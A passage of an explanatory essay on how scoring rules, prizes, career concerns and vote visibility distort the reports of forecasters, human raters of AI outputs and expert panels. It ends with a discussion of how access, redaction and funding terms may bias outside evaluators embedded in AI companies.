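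These tests used forecasts that people had made under ordinary scoring, so they can't show whether WOMAC makes anyone more honest. The researchers prove, under assumptions that include independent errors, that honesty can be an equilibrium if an organiser scores forecasters against the true probabilities. They don't prove it for WOMAC, which only estimates those probabilities.

Like peer prediction, WOMAC could penalise a judge who knows something that the best peers don't. Ana alone knows that the dose in the reference book is outdated. If she reports a 95% chance of a fault in a faulty reply and the best of her colleagues report 5%, her squared error is 0.0025 against the truth but 0.81 against their reports. Small panels are also a difficulty, because the smallest group in the tests had 100 people and the top 5% of an 11-judge panel is less than one person.

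### Sharing the prize money

Forecasting tournaments often divide the prize money instead of giving it all to the winner. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the forecasting platform's current rules. On each question, a forecaster's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between their logarithmic score and everyone else's. Metaculus ranks forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores and awards prizes in proportion to the square of that sum. Forecasters with a negative sum get nothing.

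Metaculus introduced these rules in 2024. It says that under the old rules one person sometimes won more than 90% of the pool, which discouraged others from taking part. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains that making prizes proportional to the total score, rather than its square, would have spread the money too thinly. When Metaculus applied the new rules to past tournaments, squaring the score reduced the best forecaster's average share from 41% to 21% and raised the top ten's combined share from 61% to 73%.

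Metaculus calls the system "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. To see why the number of questions matters, suppose exaggerating lowers a forecaster's average total by 10% but makes it 50% more variable.

| Tournament | Strategy | Average total | Standard deviation | Average squared total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Honest | 100 | 100 | About 19,000 |
| Short | Exaggerate | 90 | 150 | About 27,000 |
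| 100 times as long | Honest | 10,000 | 1,000 | About 101 million |
| 100 times as long | Exaggerate | 9,000 | 1,500 | About 83 million |

The last column assumes that totals follow a normal distribution and counts negative totals as zero. Squaring makes a gamble worthwhile in the short tournament but not in the long one. People near the bottom still have more reason to gamble, because falling further below zero carries no extra penalty. Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50, so a forecaster on course for $45 may take a risk to reach $50.

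Even when a contest divides its prize money evenly, a high rank still brings reputation. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for their travel to a conference. Metaculus' *Bridgewater Contest*, which ran from January to March 2026 with the investment firm Bridgewater, offered $30,000 in prizes and a chance of work at the firm. Top forecasters in the previous contest had received multiple offers. Another 2026 contest, Bridgewater's *Submit Your Forecast*, had only five winners and advertised a career opportunity as well as money. Someone who mainly wants the job still has a reason to aim for a top rank, however evenly the organiser divides the money.

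Organisers can at least prevent people from adjusting their forecasts to their place in the rankings. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* based its rankings and $10,000 prize pool on a single snapshot of forecasts taken on January 17. Later updates affected only the site's own leaderboards, so nobody could wait until December, see that they were behind, and gamble to catch up.

### Leaderboards and bonuses for raters

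This research concerns forecasters, so applying it to people who judge AI outputs is an inference. But the same incentives arise whenever judges compete on scores. Suppose each of 11 raters gets up to 10 cents per item under the quadratic rule for 400 scored items, and the top scorer gets a €200 bonus. A rater who moves every report 10 percentage points away from their belief loses only 40 cents in total expected pay under the rule. They come out ahead on average if this raises their chance of the bonus by more than 0.2 percentage points.

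Raters who only approve or flag face similar pressure. Suppose a rater is one correct answer behind the leader with one gold item left. The rater thinks the reply is probably faulty and expects the leader to flag it. Flagging it too would leave the gap unchanged, so the rater can only catch up by approving it. Raters don't usually know which items are gold, so those who are behind may also go against the likely verdict on ordinary items.

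A "top rater" bonus also gives judges a reason to keep useful knowledge to themselves. If Ana tells her colleagues about the outdated reference book, their scores improve and her chance of the bonus falls.

The simplest remedy is to pay all judges for their own scores and drop the bonus for rank. Private feedback on each judge's misses and false alarms can replace the public leaderboard. If the organisation has money for only one prize, it can use the item-by-item lotteries, though the winner will often not be the best judge. If it wants to keep a contest for the highest score, it should hide the standings until the end. Monroe and colleagues similarly suggest limiting what leaderboards reveal during data science competitions. Hiding the standings makes it harder for judges to play safe or gamble according to their rank, but they still have a reason to exaggerate if only first place pays.

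An organisation with a leaderboard can test the leaderboard's effect by hiding it from a random half of the judges for a month, while keeping everyone's pay the same. It should then compare the two groups' reports on the same gold items, separately for judges who began the month near the top and near the bottom. If low-ranked judges who can see the leaderboard give more extreme probabilities than low-ranked judges who can't, without being more accurate, the leaderboard is probably encouraging them to gamble.

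## Career incentives and expert panels

Judges still have an interest in promotion even after the prize for first place is dropped. The salaried pharmacist in the earlier list lost no pay for a mistake, but faced an incident review after a miss and a complaint after a false alarm. For people in that position, the stakes depend on which mistakes are discovered, what others infer from them about ability, and who can see how each person voted.

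### Errors that nobody discovers

As with the contract rater's gold items, a judge's expected penalty for an error is the penalty in the payoff table multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the error. Suppose a hospital records 4 points against a judge for a miss and 1 point for a false alarm, and it considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm.

| Situation | False alarms discovered | Misses discovered | Judge's real costs | Judge's threshold |
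|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error comes to light | 100% | 100% | 1 : 4 | 0.20 |
| The team waiting for replies complains, but patients rarely notice faults | 90% | 10% | 0.9 : 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Harm makes the news, but nobody hears about sound replies held back | 5% | 90% | 0.05 : 3.6 | 0.01 |

In the second situation, a pharmacist who wants a clean record should approve a reply that has a 60% chance of a fault, even though the hospital's official penalties are exactly right.

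In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) models officials who face this kind of one-sided complaint when they hand out something that every applicant wants but only some should get, such as a welfare benefit. People who are wrongly refused complain, while people who wrongly receive the benefit keep quiet, so an official can avoid trouble by saying yes. Prendergast shows that an organisation may then do best to ignore some legitimate complaints, bias its investigations against applicants and take longer over decisions. These measures look like bad service from outside, but they stop officials from giving in to everyone who might complain.

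Prendergast (2002) argues in *Consumers and Agency Problems* that feedback such as complaints improves decisions when the people giving it want what the organisation wants, and can make them worse otherwise. A patient who reports a wrong dose wants the same thing as the hospital, but a sales team that wants its replies sent by Friday may not share its company's aims.

Prendergast later found that Los Angeles police made about 40% fewer arrests per reported crime after the department began investigating complaints against officers more strictly in 1998. Arrests recovered when the department relaxed the policy. People who are arrested can complain about the officer, but a victim rarely knows which officer failed to make an arrest. Some of the arrests that officers stopped making may have been bad ones, so the fall doesn't measure the harm done, but it shows how strongly one-sided complaints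 can affect experienced professionals.

Drug regulators are under pressure to refuse drugs. A regulator that approves a drug that kills people can expect hearings and newspaper stories. If it refuses a drug that would have saved people, nobody can tell which of the patients who died would have lived. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug would be best for patients. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best level of risk was roughly ten times the usual 2.5%.

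That gap doesn't prove that reviewers are protecting their careers, because a society may decide that harm caused by an approved drug is worse than harm from a disease. The results of holding up a drug can also become visible. Frances Kelsey, the US reviewer who held up thalidomide, received a presidential award in 1962, after the drug had caused birth defects in countries that allowed it. Without the evidence from those countries, few people would have known that she was right. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the US regulator's headquarters, which made the harm from slow approvals visible too.

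### Looking competent

A judge may care more about seeming competent than about being right, even when every error is discovered. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein show how this concern can lead people to copy one another. Their argument also applies to reviewers of AI outputs.

Suppose half of all reviewers are skilled. Skilled reviewers all get the same impression of a reply, because they notice the same evidence, and that impression is right 75% of the time. The other reviewers guess. Half of replies are faulty, and no reviewer knows whether they are skilled. Ben gives his verdict on a reply, then Chloe gives hers, and their manager later learns whether the reply was faulty. If the manager assumes that both reported their own impressions, the chance that Chloe is skilled is as follows.

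| Chloe's verdict | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Ben's | 64% | 50% |
| Different from Ben's | 50% | 17% |

Being wrong alone hurts Chloe's reputation much more than being wrong with Ben, since the same evidence could have misled two skilled people. If her impression differs from his, each is equally likely to be right. Agreeing with him then gives her an expected reputation of 57%, and disagreeing gives her 33%, so to protect her reputation she should repeat his verdict whatever she saw. If later reviewers reason the same way, a panel of 11 can return a unanimous verdict based on one person's evidence.

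Judges who give their verdicts before seeing their colleagues' can't copy them, but they can still lean towards the answer they think everyone expects. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse this in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*. Suppose most people expect 2% of a chatbot's replies to be faulty next month. A forecaster's own evidence points to 4% and is as reliable as the general view, so the honest forecast is halfway between them, at 3%. A client who assumes that forecast is honest will infer that the forecaster's evidence pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects the true figure to be around 3%, and would look better informed if the client thought the evidence had pointed there. A forecast of 2.5% would give the client that impression, because it is halfway between 2% and 3%.

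Clients who understand this will trust the forecasts less, and in equilibrium the forecasts lose detail. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that forecasters competing for a single prize instead exaggerate how far their evidence departs from the general view, because fewer rivals would share the prize if they were right. A consultant who hopes to become known for one startling prediction has much the same incentive.

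Career stage can affect whether experts feel more pressure to stay near the consensus or to stand out from it. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. The same was true after bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Lamont (2002) found that economic forecasters made more radical predictions as they became older and better established. Trainees and senior experts on the same panel may therefore have different stakes even if they have the same contract.

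### Who can see the votes

Making votes public can help hold judges responsible, but it also gives them a reason to vote in ways that impress observers. In *Decision Making in Committees*, Levy (2007) models committee members who want to appear competent. When outsiders see only the committee's decision, members lean towards the option that the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a large majority, for instance, they vote against it more often than they would if their votes were public. Levy finds that secret voting, combined with the right voting rule, can produce better decisions than public voting.

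In Visser and Swank's *On Committees of Experts* (2007), committee members also want to look well informed. Competent people would tend to see the same thing, so open disagreement makes the members look less competent. They therefore present a united front, and a manager who receives a unanimous report can't tell whether the experts agreed or hid their disagreement. The wish to look well informed also makes unconventional decisions more attractive, because such decisions suggest that the committee had strong evidence.

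The best evidence from real committees comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Its staff had taped and transcribed meetings since the 1970s, but most members didn't know that the records survived. In October 1993 the records' existence became public, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts five years after each meeting. Members who had spoken freely before then now knew that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

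Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, read transcripts from before and after the change and recorded whether members voiced disagreement with the interest rate proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Members did so less often once they knew their words would be published. But a comparison over time can't rule out other causes, such as the steadier economy of the mid-1990s, which gave members less to disagree about.

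Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) dealt with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* by comparing new members with experienced ones, who had less to prove. They used a computer model to sort what members said in 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006 into 40 topics. After 1993, compared with experienced colleagues, new members covered more topics and cited more figures when discussing the economy, which suggests better preparation. But when the committee discussed what to do, they spoke less and stayed closer to Greenspan's topics. A measure of how much members influenced later discussion suggested that the benefit of preparation outweighed the loss of debate.

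So openness seems to have made new members work harder and disagree less. The balance may be worse for a hospital panel, since a manager who sees votes the next morning is a more immediate threat than a historian who reads a transcript five years later. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2018) supports this concern with a laboratory experiment in which members pooled their information less well when outsiders could see more of what they said and how they voted.

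### Changing what a career depends on

The hospital can correct one-sided discovery by looking for both kinds of error. Suppose a judge approves 900 replies a month and flags 100. If a specialist who doesn't know the verdicts checks a random 10% of each group, every miss and every false alarm has the same 10% chance of discovery. Complaints would still reveal extra false alarms, so the hospital should fix any error a complaint reveals but count only the errors found by the audit in the judge's record. If the hospital can check only 5% of approvals but 10% of flags, it can count each miss it finds as two.

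A single month of audit results is weak evidence of how good a judge is. If 27 of the 900 approvals were misses, the audit would find about three, but it could easily find one or six by chance. A single serious incident is even weaker evidence. If two judges each handle 100 faulty replies a year, a careful one who misses 5% of faults would let through about five, and a careless one who misses 15% would let through about fifteen.

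| Rule for starting a review | Careful judge is reviewed | Careless judge is reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one miss | 99% | Almost 100% |
| At least ten misses | 3% | 94% |

An organisation that holds a review after every miss gives careful judges a reason to flag everything and learns almost nothing about who is careless. It may still need to investigate each incident to find out what went wrong with the AI system or the screen, but it can keep that investigation separate from promotion decisions. A fixed cut-off of ten would also weaken the incentives of anyone far from it, as pass marks for gold items do, so the hospital should use the count as one piece of evidence.

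The Federal Reserve results suggest that votes should be hidden from the people judges want to impress, but not from everyone. A quality office can keep each judge's verdicts, compare them with audit results and give the manager a yearly summary. The manager otherwise sees only the panel's decisions. Judges then still have a reason to prepare, but aren't exposed for a single unpopular vote. This protection is weaker in small panels and fails when the panel is unanimous, because everyone then knows how each member voted.

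Fixed, non-renewable terms help when a judge's main worry is keeping the job. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve for eight years and can't be reappointed, so they have no second term to lose. A judge can still hope for a good job afterwards, so an organisation that uses fixed terms should also limit moves to companies whose products the judge has assessed. Short renewable terms work badly because the judge has to please whoever decides on renewal and has little time to build a record.

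### Weighting experts by their record

Organisations often consult experts on questions with little data, such as how likely a volcano is to erupt. They can't simply count votes, and they tend to give famous experts more weight. Formally collecting such judgments is called expert elicitation. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for it that weights experts by their measured performance instead of their fame.

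Each expert answers seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know, and real questions, whose answers they want to find out. For example, a seed question might be how many of 2,000 replies audited last March contained a wrong dose, and a real question might be how many of 2,000 will contain one next year. For each question, the expert gives three numbers: a low figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

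If the expert's uncertainty is realistic, 5% of true values should fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high ones, and 5% above the high figure. Let *pᵢ* be these expected shares and *sᵢ* the actual shares across *N* seed questions. The mismatch is

*D* = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*).

The calibration score is the probability that a realistic expert would do at least this badly by luck. It is approximately the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2*ND. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that luck is an implausible explanation for the expert's poor performance.

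An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question, let *rᵢ* be the share of a common background range that falls in each of the expert's four intervals. The score is Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *rᵢ*), averaged over the questions, and it rises as the expert's ranges get narrower. The expert's weight is calibration multiplied by information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The example below uses two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

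| | Realistic expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the low figure | 1 | 3 |
| Between low and middle | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 4 | 2 |
| Above the high figure | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Calibration × information | 0.50 | 0.002 |

The overconfident expert's ranges are twice as informative, but the realistic expert gets more than 99% of the weight. Given enough seed questions, experts who want the most influence do best by stating their honest uncertainty rather than sounding certain. Reports usually list the experts without showing who gave which answer, so experts can depart from their employer's position without doing so publicly. The organisers keep a record of who said what so that reviewers can check the scores.

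It is less clear that the weights improve the combined answer. Clemen (2008) examined 14 studies, predicting each seed question with weights calculated from the others. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine studies, a result that could easily occur by chance. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 later studies. They calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 studies.

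Most of that advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but somewhat less well calibrated. An organisation that needs a precise estimate for a budget may find this trade-off worthwhile. One that mainly wants to avoid surprises has a better case for equal weights, which also need no seed questions. Performance on seed questions about last year's faults may also be a poor predictor of who understands a new kind of fault.

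### Private answers and structured discussion

Two other methods rely more on discussion. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework developed by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, the experts first write down their judgments privately. A facilitator then helps them compare these judgments and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. An expert can accept that answer without admitting to having been wrong. But the group still has to reach it together, so a junior expert may defer to a senior one. A good facilitator can spot this by asking why someone has abandoned their first judgment.

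In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts investigate the question and give a first estimate, see everyone's estimates without names, and discuss the reasons for the differences. Each expert then gives a second estimate privately, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, with equal or unequal weights. The experts don't have to agree, and colleagues can't see who changed their mind.

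IDEA is probably the safer choice for judges whose careers depend on one another. Ana could explain that the reference book gives an outdated dose, and her colleagues could act on that without conceding in front of their manager. SHELF suits questions where the reasoning matters more than the number, as long as no one in the room controls anyone else's promotion. Neither method helps if all the experts depend on the same outside company.

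### Evaluators inside AI companies

That problem is now practical, because AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, would get "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators judge whole models and safety practices instead of single replies, but they can make the same two errors, warning about a risk that doesn't exist or giving reassurance about a real one.

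The terms differ between companies and between evaluators at the same company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's arrangement, and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's conditions on publishing.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
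|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more | Selected models, records and staff |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | No results about internal-only models | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
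| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in set categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Access determines what evaluators can find, but if the company can end that access, it also affects their stakes. Suppose an evaluator thinks missing a danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, so it would issue a critical report if it put the probability of danger above 0.2. If any critical report, right or wrong, also carries a risk of losing future access that the evaluator considers as bad as a false alarm, that threshold rises to 0.4. This can happen without any threat from the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over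 it, and cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

Limits on access can also affect what is at stake for employees who might help. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore can't raise bad news in detail without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

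Redaction affects which errors outsiders can discover. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and might help rival companies move faster. That reason is legitimate, but readers can't check whether METR was too harsh or too lenient. Anthropic can, and it has more reason to dispute a conclusion that was too harsh than to publicise one that was too lenient.

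The terms didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This partial disagreement shows that an evaluator can keep some independence without controlling its own access, though not that METR would publish a much more damaging finding as readily.

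METR may also have reasons to lean the other way. It is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. A warning might impress donors who worry about AI risk more than reassurance would, and a group that wants to be known for toughness could exaggerate like Ottaviani and Sørensen's contestants. An evaluator's contract therefore doesn't reveal the direction of its bias.

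In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and methods as possible, so that outside scientists can tell competent evaluators from "overly-friendly" ones. Cotra, who is involved in METR's investigations, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. All three evaluators in the table can say when restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI declined. These rights discourage companies from hiding evidence, but readers learn only that something is missing.

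Financial ties vary as much as access. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The consultancy Accenture is another embedded evaluator, at Anthropic. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

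An experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that view (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). Plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and their plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the pool alone may not explain the result. An inspector can also repeat a pollution reading within weeks, while it may take years to learn whether an evaluator was right about an AI model.

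AI companies could still copy much of this design. They could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators, guarantee access for a fixed period whatever the evaluators report, and let a second team with the same access check a random sample of conclusions, including the reassuring ones. Someone outside the company would have to settle disputes over redaction. OpenAI has partly met this requirement by agreeing that Transluce's full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear disputes. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.
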